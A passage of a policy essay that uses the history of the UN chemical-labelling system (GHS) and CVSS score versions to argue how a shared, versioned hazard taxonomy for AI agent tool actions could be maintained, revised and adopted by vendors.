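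Most amendments are small. The eleventh edition clarifies the criteria for aerosols and explains how to use non-animal methods to classify substances that cause skin allergies. The ozone class has a new name, so software that searches for the old one will no longer find it.

### Why countries stay on different editions

Most workplace laws name a particular edition of the GHS, and moving to a later one takes a new law or regulation. Argentina's labour ministry adopted the fifth edition for workplaces in 2015, according to model legislation from UNITAR, the UN's training institute. The table is based on the United Nations report of May 2025, supplemented by later notices for the United States and China.

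| Country | Edition for workplace chemicals | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Seventh | Completed the move from the third in January 2023 |
| Canada | Seventh, with parts of the eighth | Transition from the fifth ended in December 2025 |
| United States | Seventh, with parts of the eighth | Transition from the third runs until May 2028 |
| South Africa | GHS rules in force since 2022 | Reviewing them against the tenth |
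| China | National standards from 2013 | Drafts based on the eleventh, December 2025 |

Moving to a new edition can take years, as it did in the United States. OSHA adopted the third edition in 2012, when the fourth was already out. It announced work on an update in November 2016, proposed a rule in February 2021 and issued the final version in May 2024. The seventh edition came out after that work was announced, and by the time the rule was final, the tenth had been out for ten months. North Carolina Department of Labor's *Hazard Communication Standard* (2025) reprints the rule, which OSHA describes as "primarily" aligned with the seventh edition because it also borrows from the eighth.

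Suppliers then get time to comply. In January 2026, four days before the first deadline, OSHA postponed every deadline by four months because its guidance was not ready. Under OSHA's *Hazard Communication Standard* (2026), suppliers of single substances had until 19 May 2026 and suppliers of mixtures have until 19 November 2027. Employers have until 19 May 2028 to finish training and workplace labels for mixtures, by which time the text they are adopting will be about 11 years old.

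States that run their own workplace-safety programmes must also change their rules. North Carolina adopted OSHA's text verbatim from January 2025, and Washington followed 13 months later. The Washington State Department of Labor and Industries (2025) amended 12 sections of its code, changing "Revision 3" to "Revision 7" in the first.

Before OSHA changed its rule, it did not let manufacturers use the seventh edition where its criteria differ from the earlier edition's, as they do for aerosols. OSHA also doubted that market pressure would get all suppliers to use the same edition, because suppliers pay for new labels while much of the benefit goes to workers and fire crews, who are not their customers.

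During the transition, American suppliers may follow the old rule, the new one or both. OSHA took the same approach after 2012. In *Modification of the Hazard Communication Standard (HCS)*, OSHA accepts that workplaces will have both old and new labels for a time, and does not require employers to keep two sets.

China has a separate standard for each hazard class, so its national system can end up with a mixture of editions. According to APA Engineering, a compliance vendor, the industry ministry published draft standards for six classes on 23 December 2025 and took comments for one week. Flammable liquids were to follow later. Until they do, a solvent's skin hazards and its flammability could come under different editions.

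Transport rules are much better synchronised. The main international agreements on moving dangerous goods by sea, air, road and rail all switched to the latest UN text on 1 January 2025. Brazil's maritime rules follow the current international code automatically, so it needs no new rule for each edition. The drawback of automatic adoption is that a country accepts amendments before its own legislators have seen them. Some countries' inland transport rules lag behind, and the United Nations reports that this still causes trouble for goods transferred from ship to truck.

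### What a revision costs

OSHA estimated that its update would cost industry $5.1 million a year and save it $35 million. The savings come from simpler labels for very small containers and permission to leave old labels on goods already packed for shipment. Moving to the seventh edition accounts for much of the cost and none of those savings, though OSHA also expected easier trade and modest safety gains that it could not quantify.

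The largest disagreement was over the cost of updating one safety data sheet. For a product that needed reclassifying, OSHA estimated 54 minutes to just over two hours of a specialist's time, or $55 to $128. Chemical distributors estimated $400 to nearly $1,600, including staff review, training and messages to customers. Lubricant makers estimated $400 to $600.

Part of the gap comes from what each side counted. OSHA left out work companies would have done anyway and assumed they would add the new wording during their next routine update. The lubricant makers replied that routine updates are mostly small edits, such as a changed name, and don't involve reviewing every sheet. OSHA raised its time estimate slightly and lengthened the transition, which makes its assumption more plausible. A revision costs companies little if they get enough notice to combine it with work they already planned.

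New labels for agent tools should be cheaper to distribute, but someone still has to work out which old ones are wrong.

### Four kinds of change

The work needed after a revision depends on the kind of change.

| Change | Chemical example | Possible agent example | Effect on an old label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Clearer criteria for aerosols | A note that removing a post does not undo a disclosure | Still true, unless the classifier had misread the rule |
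| Moved cut-off | Category 4 for toxic gases extended from 5,000 to 20,000 ppm | "Restorable" needs 30 days of stored versions, not 7 | Can become false while looking normal |
| Split category | Flammable gases, Category 1, divided into 1A and 1B | External communication divided into private and public | True but less precise, unless a new category reuses the old name |
| New class | Global warming | An agent widening its own permissions | True as far as it goes, but a missing warning proves nothing |

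Changing a cut-off is the most dangerous kind of revision because the label looks the same afterward. Suppose a taxonomy labels an editing tool "restorable" if old versions are kept for at least 7 days, and a revision raises the minimum to 30. If a storage service keeps old versions for 14 days, its tool would qualify under the old rule but not the new one, and a client using the new rule would wrongly trust the old label. Software can correct the label only if its record includes the 14-day retention period.

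The seventh edition split Category 1 flammable gases into 1A and the milder 1B. A gas goes in 1B if it needs a concentration above 6% in air to burn or if its flame spreads slower than 10 centimetres a second, provided that it neither ignites by itself nor is chemically unstable. The statement for 1B is "Flammable gas", while 1A keeps "Extremely flammable gas". An old Category 1 label on a slow-burning refrigerant still has the correct category, but its hazard statement now overstates the danger, which is an error on the safe side. If the UN had called the milder half "Category 1" and renamed the more severe half, old labels on hydrogen would have understated the danger.

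A new test method changes the evidence for a classification but not what the categories mean. When OSHA updated the methods it cites, it kept the older ones valid where it could, so companies did not have to reclassify chemicals they had already tested.

### How CVSS scores moved between versions

Version 3.0 of CVSS, the 0-to-10 severity score for software vulnerabilities, replaced the 2007 version in 2015. The change was large, and anyone can recalculate its effect on scores because both formulas are published. The scores below apply each formula to the usual ratings for each kind of flaw. The severity labels for version 2 come from the US National Vulnerability Database.

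| Flaw | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger can read fragments of a server's memory (Heartbleed, 2014) | 5.0, Medium | 7.5, High |
| A stranger can partly read, alter and disrupt a system, and seriously enough for version 3's top ratings | 7.5, High | 9.8, Critical |
| A malicious document takes over the computer of whoever opens it | 9.3, High | 7.8, High |
| A logged-in user can plant a script in a page that others view | 3.5, Low | 5.4, Medium |

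None of these flaws changed. The score for Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software, rose mostly because version 3 redefined how leaks are rated. Version 2 rated the Heartbleed leak as partial because an attacker could not choose which data came back. Under version 3, a leak gets the top rating if any of the leaked data, such as a private key, can do serious direct damage. The leak contributes 2.0 points to the version 2 score and 3.6 to the version 3 score, and the rest comes from how easy the attack is.

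The malicious document's score moved in the opposite direction, so nobody can convert old scores by adding a fixed amount. Software can't translate the underlying ratings one by one either, because version 2 used a single rating of attack complexity to cover both technical difficulty and the need for a victim to click on something. Version 3 rates these separately. An analyst who has only the old rating can't tell which of the two it reflected and has to check the details of the flaw.

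The new scores also changed what existing policies required. A company that promised to fix everything rated 4.0 or higher would have ignored the planted script under version 2 but had to fix it under version 3, even though nobody had decided to make the policy stricter.

CVSS handled some parts of its move from version 2 to version 3 well. A version 3 record starts with its version number, which version 2 records lacked. The National Vulnerability Database scored new flaws under both versions from late 2015 to July 2022, then stopped issuing version 2 scores but kept the old ones. Reusing abbreviations was a worse choice. "AC:L" appears in both versions with different meanings, so a record that has lost its version number is easy to misread.

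Version 3.1, in 2019, added no new ratings and mostly clarified the old ones. It also rewrote the rounding rule, because different programs could calculate slightly different scores from the same ratings. It still got its own version number, which let readers tell which rounding rule applied.

### Agents change faster than the UN meets

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. It has found that this length doubles within months. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, for example, it would grow about a hundredfold in one two-year GHS cycle. If models could complete 20-hour tasks at the start of the cycle, models at the end could complete 2,000-hour tasks, which is about a year of full-time work.

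Many hazard classes would not need to change. Deleting a file that has no backup destroys it whether the agent can work alone for an hour or a year, and the effect of a bank transfer or an email to an outsider does not depend on that either. A criterion based on the tool call and the state of its target is about as stable as one based on a chemical's flash point.

Other classes contain a hidden assumption about what agents can do:

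- Delegation. An agent that starts a helper makes one call, and its possible effects grow with what the helper can finish unsupervised.
- Combinations of tools. Testers might clear a set of tools in 2026 because no agent could manage the twelve steps needed to misuse it. A later model might manage them easily.
- Sensitivity of data. A file without names may seem harmless to publish until models become good at working out whom it describes.
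- Cost of recovery. Better agents could make some grades milder. If a model can rebuild a deleted index in minutes, a change that was hard to recover from becomes compensable. But this doesn't help where recovery needs another person's consent.

A custodian could review these classes more often and attach a review date to each. It could review the deletion class on the ordinary cycle.

MCP is revised more often than the GHS. Its maintainers name each revision of the specification by date, and there have been five, about five months apart on average: 5 November 2024, 26 March 2025, 18 June 2025, 25 November 2025 and 28 July 2026. They change the date only when they make a change that older software can't handle. Up to the November 2025 revision, a client proposed a version when it connected, the server accepted it or offered another, and the client disconnected if they had no version in common.

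This procedure ensures that the two programs can exchange messages, but it doesn't cover the meaning of a hazard label. The maintainers could clarify what "destructive" means without changing MCP's version date, since old software would still process the field. The date also doesn't show when a developer last examined a tool. A hazard taxonomy therefore needs its own version number on each label.

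### A worked example: splitting "external communication"

Suppose version 1 of a taxonomy has a class called "external communication" for any call that delivers content to someone outside the user's organisation. Users of the taxonomy complain that the class covers both an email to one client and a post on the open web. Version 2, published on 1 March 2027, splits the class.

Each class has a code whose meaning never changes. The class in version 1 is COM-1. The custodian retires that code and creates COM-2 for private messages, which only the recipients fixed at the time of sending can read, and COM-3 for public posts, which other people can read too. Nobody may reuse COM-1. The class names can change or appear in Japanese because software relies only on the codes.

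An email tool's label would change as follows:

| Part of the label | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | COM-1 | COM-2 |
| Displayed name | External communication | Private message |
| Taxonomy version | 1 | 2 |
| Tool and version | `send_email` 3.4 | `send_email` 3.4 |
| Recorded fact | Delivers only to the addresses in the call | Delivers only to the addresses in the call |

The tool has not changed, so its own version stays at 3.4. The recorded fact lets software assign the new class through a crosswalk:

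| Old label | What the record contains | New label |
|---|---|---|
| COM-1 | Only recipients fixed at sending can read it | COM-2 |
| COM-1 | Other people can read it | COM-3 |
| COM-1 | Nothing about who can read it | COM-3, marked "converted, not assessed" |

The last row is the cautious default, which assumes the more severe of the two possibilities. The mark shows that this is an assumption rather than a finding. The default will often be wrong. If 90 of 100 unexplained COM-1 labels belong to ordinary email tools, clients will show 90 unnecessary warnings about public posts until the developers update the labels. Developers who recorded the audience in version 1 avoid these warnings.

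Some calls need more than the crosswalk. An email to a mailing list has only one address, but the call belongs in COM-3 if the list has a public archive. The label for `send_email` would have to give COM-3 as its worst case, with COM-2 for calls where the client has checked that the address isn't such a list.

Converting in the other direction is easy, because COM-2 and COM-3 both become COM-1. An old client that receives a COM-2 label can look it up in the crosswalk and apply its rule for COM-1. If the client can't get the crosswalk, it should treat the tool as unclassified.

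Permission rules need more care than labels. A ban on COM-1 should carry over to both new classes, but a permission should carry over only to COM-2 until the company confirms that it wants to allow the other class too. A company that let agents take COM-1 actions without asking may have been thinking only of email, and extending its permission to both classes would let agents post publicly in its name.

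Version 1 labels also need an end date, say 1 September 2027. Until then, a tool may carry either version's label or both, as chemicals may in the United States. This six-month transition is short compared with OSHA's four years, but a developer can send out a new label with the next software update. After the end date, clients treat a version 1 label as "not assessed", which puts abandoned tools in the group that clients handle most cautiously, and nobody has to find their developers.

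Logs and incident reports keep their old labels and version numbers permanently. To find out whether outside messages cause more trouble in 2028 than in 2026, an analyst can add the COM-2 and COM-3 counts and compare the total with the old COM-1 count. The analyst can tell whether public posts alone became more common only if someone recorded who could read each message in 2026.

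## Who maintains a shared taxonomy and why vendors would adopt it

A shared taxonomy needs a maintainer to retire old codes, publish crosswalks and decide when old labels expire. A UN sub-committee does this work for chemicals, but no government has to follow its decisions. A maintainer for agent actions would probably have no power to bind vendors either, so few might use its criteria even if they were good.

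### The UN sub-committee

The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) created the sub-committee three years before the GHS was finished. ECOSOC's *Reconfiguration of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (1999) names the sub-committee the "custodian" of the system. Its duties are to keep the criteria up to date, explain how to apply them, promote their use and collect feedback. A parent committee endorses its recommendations but is not expected to reopen the technical questions.

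The arrangement needed few new resources. ECOSOC attached the GHS sub-committee to an existing body for dangerous goods, on the condition that total meeting time didn't grow. The new sub-committee got ten of the 38 meeting days in its first two years. The organisations that drafted the GHS still lead the technical work on their own parts of it.

Governments join the UN sub-committee by applying, and García Couto listed 36 full members in March 2025. Other governments, international organisations and trade associations can attend as observers. ECOSOC asked members to work by consensus "whenever possible". One government can slow a change but can't veto it. When members can't agree, a simple majority of the country delegations voting is enough to adopt a proposal, according to *Report on the United Nations (UN) Sub-Committee of Experts (SCE)* by ACA, the American paint industry's association.

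According to the United Nations, 11 full members of the sub-committee took no part in 2023–2024, including Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal and Zambia, four of its five African members. Over the same two years, 47 non-governmental organisations took part in the work of the parent committee and its sub-committees, compared with 26 full-member countries. ACA says it attends, through a global coatings council, to argue for its industry.

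The sub-committee cannot compel anyone to adopt the GHS. Governments agreed in 2002 to aim for a working system by 2008, and between 2003 and 2021 ECOSOC passed ten resolutions inviting those that had not adopted it to do so, according to the United Nations text. A 2023 conference on chemicals set the current target of 2030. Governments don't have to report whether they have adopted the GHS, so researchers have had to find out for themselves.

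### Which countries adopted the GHS

In *The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals* (2017), Persson, Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure GHS adoption. They coded the law of 193 countries as it stood on 1 April 2017, using UN and industry surveys, web searches and interviews. They covered workplaces, consumer products and agriculture, but not transport, which has its own scheme. They classed a country as a full adopter if it had binding GHS law in all three sectors, and as a partial adopter if it had such law in one or two. They included binding laws that used an old edition of the GHS or had not yet come into force, but excluded voluntary standards.

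By this measure, 50 countries (26%) had adopted the GHS fully, 15 (8%) partially and 128 (66%) not at all. The United States, Canada, Japan and Australia had adopted it only partially because their laws covered just the workplace. The EU's 28 members at the time made up more than half of the full adopters.

Persson and colleagues then combined full and partial adopters and tested which characteristics were associated with adoption. They tested each indicator alone, then all of them together in a logistic regression, which estimates each one's effect while holding the others constant. The last column converts their coefficients into odds.

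| Indicator | Taken alone | Change in the odds of adoption, others held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | Much higher among adopters | 13 times |
| ILO safety conventions ratified | 55% of countries with at least one had adopted, 20% of those with none | 5.6 times |
| Political globalization (treaties, embassies, memberships) | Higher among adopters | 5.3 times |
| Trade as a share of the economy | Slightly higher among adopters | 2.3 times |
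| WTO membership | 38% of members had adopted, 15% of non-members | Not significant |
| Chemicals treaties ratified | No significant difference | Not significant |
| GDP per person | Higher among adopters | Not significant |
| Total GDP | Higher among adopters | Not significant |

For measures on a continuous scale, the change corresponds to an increase of one standard deviation. If a country had a 10% chance of adopting the GHS, a one-standard-deviation increase in government effectiveness would raise that chance to about 60%. The paper's text and table differ on whether safety conventions or political globalization came second, but the two are too close for the order to matter.

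Nearly every country had ratified the chemicals treaties, including most of those that never adopted the GHS. Ratifying a treaty is much less work than rewriting the rules for every label in the country. Barbados's government approved a detailed GHS strategy in 2013, but most of the planned activities had still not happened when the researchers interviewed an official, because of political delay and too few staff. Vendors' pledges to support safe agents may be a similarly poor guide to which of them will classify their tools.

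Persson and colleagues acknowledge that these findings don't prove what causes adoption. Effective governments also tend to be rich (the correlation is 0.74), so the regression can't cleanly separate administrative skill from money. Countries that ratified safety conventions may care more about workers, or they may have officials who already know the subject. The analysis also counts each EU member separately, even though they adopted the GHS through a single regulation. The web searches were in English, with Spanish terms for Latin America, and could have missed laws in other languages. The study doesn't follow laws after they pass, so it can't show whether anyone enforces them.

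Fifteen countries had adopted the GHS although their indicators made it unlikely. Several were in the EU or wanted closer ties with it, and four were writing joint rules within the Eurasian Economic Union. Zambia had received years of help from donors. The researchers also named ten countries, including Chile, Colombia, South Africa and Ukraine, that had not adopted the GHS although their indicators made it likely.

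### What moved the holdouts

All four of those countries have since adopted it, and at least two had a specific reason. In May 2018 the OECD made the GHS compulsory for its members and countries in the process of joining. Colombia was invited to join that month and issued a GHS decree in August. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Have international trade agreements supported implementation of the Globally Harmonized System* (2021) attributes adoption by Colombia, Chile and Israel to the OECD's decision. Ukraine's 2024 regulation follows EU law, which would suit a country that hopes to join the EU. These countries seem to have been able to adopt the GHS all along but lacked a reason to do so.

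Ordinary trade agreements have done much less. The agency searched 330 of them and found "chemical" in 159, but only four mention the GHS: the EU's agreement with Japan, the one between the United States, Canada and Mexico, and Britain's separate agreements with the EU and Japan. Those parties had already adopted the GHS, so the clauses can't be why they did. The clauses are also weak. For example, the chemicals annex of the UK/EU Trade and Cooperation Agreement does not require either side to "achieve any particular outcome" on the GHS.

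The agency also calculates that 56% of adopters took up the GHS to join a regional association. That figure is misleading because it counts long-standing EU members such as France, which got the GHS as part of EU law. It is better evidence that a bloc can bind its members than that countries adopt the GHS because they want to join one.

Many of the countries that have not adopted the GHS are in Africa and the Caribbean. Even counting voluntary schemes, the agency found no adopters among the 15 members of the main West African bloc or the 15 members of the Caribbean Community. Kenya has since issued chemical rules based on the GHS, and the United Nations reports projects to help 12 Caribbean states and several West African ones.

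Voluntary standards can lead to law, as they did in Argentina. UNITAR's *Obstacles and opportunities in GHS implementation and its links to trade* (2022) found that Argentina, Brazil and Ecuador began with voluntary technical standards, which gave large companies time to adapt. Argentina later replaced its standard with a binding rule that initially gave companies 180 days to comply. After companies complained, the government extended the deadline to one year for substances and two years for mixtures. UNITAR also noted that people may have to pay to read technical standards, and that the committees that write them may leave out some of those affected.

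There is much less evidence on costs and benefits, and a good deal of it comes from industry. UNITAR relied partly on the industry association ICCA's synthesis of cost-benefit papers and its country case studies. The two Swedish-backed studies have ties to government rather than industry, since Sweden's aid agency funded Persson's work and its chemicals regulator published the trade study. Neither measured the effects of adoption. The regulator cites an ILO estimate that hazardous substances kill 651,279 people a year, but there is no estimate of how many of those deaths better labels would prevent. It also notes that studies of other international standards usually link them to higher trade, though these studies are few and cover few standards. A Cefic official told Persson and colleagues that national GHS rules can also add costs for exporters, such as the cost of labels in local languages.

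### Candidates for an agent taxonomy

No organisation has the sub-committee's job for AI agents. Several have done part of it.

| Body | Relevant work | Main obstacle to becoming custodian |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Tool Annotations Interest Group | Reviews proposals for new tool labels | It can only advise |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Has hosted MCP since December 2025 | It leaves technical decisions to MCP's maintainers |
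| NIST | Published two sample taxonomies of agent tools, and began an agent standards initiative in 2026 | It belongs to one government |
| ISO/IEC | Published a standard in 2023 for how organisations manage AI | That standard doesn't grade actions |
| CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies | Writing standards to support the EU's AI Act | The Act regulates systems by their use, not by single actions |
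| OWASP | Published a top ten of agent vulnerabilities | Its list mixes causes and failures |
| MLCommons | Runs a benchmark for unsafe chatbot answers | Its hazard classes describe subject matter |

The Interest Group works most closely on this problem. Its participants include Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic, according to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog. Under its charter, published by MCP, the group is to collect use cases and judge existing and proposed labels together instead of one at a time. One of its open questions is whether MCP needs a few well-defined hints or a richer vocabulary that others can extend. The group cannot make binding changes under the charter, and any such changes have to go through MCP's ordinary proposal process.

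A taxonomy inside MCP would also miss many of the actions that matter. A coding agent can delete a home directory through its built-in shell without using an MCP server. A company would therefore need a second scheme for the agent's built-in tools, and the two would probably become inconsistent over time.

The foundation could solve part of this by publishing a taxonomy as a separate project that MCP and other protocols then refer to. It has a neutral legal home as part of the Linux Foundation, but its founders, Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block, are not neutral.

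NIST doesn't sell agents, and its workshop on agent tools gave it a head start, but other governments might see its scheme as an American rule. ISO and IEC have broader international support, since national bodies from many countries vote on their standards and laws often cite them. But they usually charge for their documents, and a volunteer who maintains a free file tool won't pay to find out how to label it. UNITAR saw this difficulty in Latin America.

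The European bodies can offer vendors the strongest legal incentive. If a company follows a standard that the European Commission has formally cited, regulators presume that the company complies with the parts of the AI Act the standard covers. A standard for human oversight could require approval for certain categories of action and would then have to define them. This would produce a taxonomy only indirectly, and the incentive would apply only to vendors covered by the Act's stricter rules.

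OWASP and MLCommons look more useful as contributors than as maintainers. MLCommons knows how to run tests that competing companies accept, and some of its people helped write the twelve classes of action proposed for banks. OWASP's volunteers collect examples of real attacks, which could show where the taxonomy is missing a class.

### Why vendors would bother

Chemical companies label their drums because they can't legally sell them otherwise. Agent vendors currently lose nothing by ignoring a shared taxonomy, while labelling takes staff time and may lose them some sales, so the pressure to adopt one has to come from another source.

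Customers could be the first to press vendors to adopt the taxonomy. A bank that buys agents for 10,000 employees can refuse any product without a coverage statement, much as the OECD now requires countries that are joining to adopt the GHS. The condition works because the vendor wants the bank's business. Directories of tools can set a similar condition for small developers who want to be listed. Anthropic, for instance, has required developers who list servers in its directory to state whether their tools only read data or can destroy it. Individual users have no such leverage, so they would depend on the labels that large buyers had demanded.

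Insurers have an interest in shared hazard classes, because they price a policy from past losses of the same kind. But they need loss records sorted by class before they can offer a discount for labelled tools, and those records don't exist yet. Insurers are therefore more likely to reinforce a taxonomy than to start one.

Incident reporting would supply the records, but if it were voluntary, a vendor that published every unrecoverable deletion under the shared code would look more dangerous than a competitor that published none. EU law avoids this problem by requiring every supplier of a hazardous mixture to report it to poison centres, though some still don't. Agent vendors would need either a similar reporting requirement or a confidential pool that publishes only totals.

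Liability is starting to matter in Europe, where the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Damage includes the destruction of data, such as family photographs, that the owner doesn't use for professional purposes. Courts must consider a product's labelling and instructions when they decide whether it is defective. A clear warning of permanent deletion could therefore help a vendor, while a false "recoverable" label could be used against it. Some vendors may conclude that a vague label is safest, and a shared taxonomy would have to discourage this by treating a vague label as a missing one.

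In the United States, the closest thing to legal pressure is the White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The announced commitments cover how companies supervise themselves and don't include a classification of agent actions, but the standards could create a need for one. To check that a company's own agents ask before taking dangerous actions, an auditor must know which actions count as dangerous, and without a shared list, auditors would have to apply a different one at each company. If the standards don't define "dangerous action", each company will probably define it to match what its product already does.

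The strongest finding about countries was that those with capable administrations adopt the GHS, and the same is likely to be true of vendors. A developer working alone at the weekend can't assign people to classify tools, as OpenAI can. Free test scripts and worked examples may persuade more small developers to adopt a shared taxonomy than any argument about safety. Zambia's experience suggests that such help has to last. An official there told the researchers that the GHS succeeded because it was part of a wider plan for managing chemicals, and UNITAR said that short projects generally ended before a country had passed a law.

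### Capture, haste and rival bodies

Large vendors may write criteria that suit their own products. A storage company that keeps deleted files for seven days would gain from a rule that calls a deletion recoverable at seven days, and its engineers would help choose the number. The Interest Group's membership makes this a realistic worry. The risk is somewhat reduced because the group's large participants build both clients and servers, as the Model Context Protocol blog points out. A lax rule would make a company's own tools look safer, but it would also make its client treat other companies' tools as safer. This protects users only where their interests match those of client developers, and it does nothing for small competitors.

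The UN lets industry attend and argue but gives only governments a vote. The custodian of an agent taxonomy could reserve most of its votes for buyers, evaluators and consumer groups, and publish the test results behind each cut-off so that outsiders can check whom it favours. But the empty seats in Geneva show that a vote is little use to an organisation that can't spare anyone to attend, so the custodian would have to pay for some of the travel and staff time. ECOSOC has asked for voluntary contributions for this purpose, with modest results so far.

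The objection to haste is that a standard written in 2027 could fix poor categories in place for decades. MCP's `destructiveHint` is a small example, since it gives a harmless edit and a permanent deletion the same value. Revising the categories helps, but every change makes a system harder to adopt. Under the United Nations text, the sub-committee is to keep the GHS stable to encourage adoption, and ICCA has made the same argument on behalf of countries that have no chemical rules yet.

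Waiting could also make a shared taxonomy harder to adopt. Persson and colleagues suggest that a country with few chemical laws may find the GHS easier to introduce because it can take the whole package "straight from the shelf", while a country with older laws has to reconcile them with the GHS. They add that older laws also leave behind experienced officials, so the effect could go either way. Vendors are now building private schemes into their products and their customers' policies, and each year of delay adds to what they would later have to undo. A reasonable compromise is to standardize only the classes that two testers can already agree on, such as permanent deletion and payments, and mark the rest as provisional. Making the first version voluntary would also let people find mistakes before any law refers to it.

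Rival bodies could also publish separate lists, with one from NIST, another from Europe and a third inside MCP. Four organisations built and maintain the GHS, and it works because they all contribute to one text with one set of codes. Similarly, if NIST wrote the deletion tests and MCP carried the resulting labels, a client would still receive labels from a single scheme. Separate lists would do harm if they used similar names for different criteria, as has already happened with the two scales that both have a grade called R2. A crosswalk can fix this only if both lists record the same facts about each action.

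Nobody can order these bodies to cooperate. ECOSOC gave chemical classification to an existing committee, but no existing committee covers all of the bodies involved here. However, if a few governments and large companies named the same list of codes in their purchasing contracts, vendors would have little reason to support a second one.
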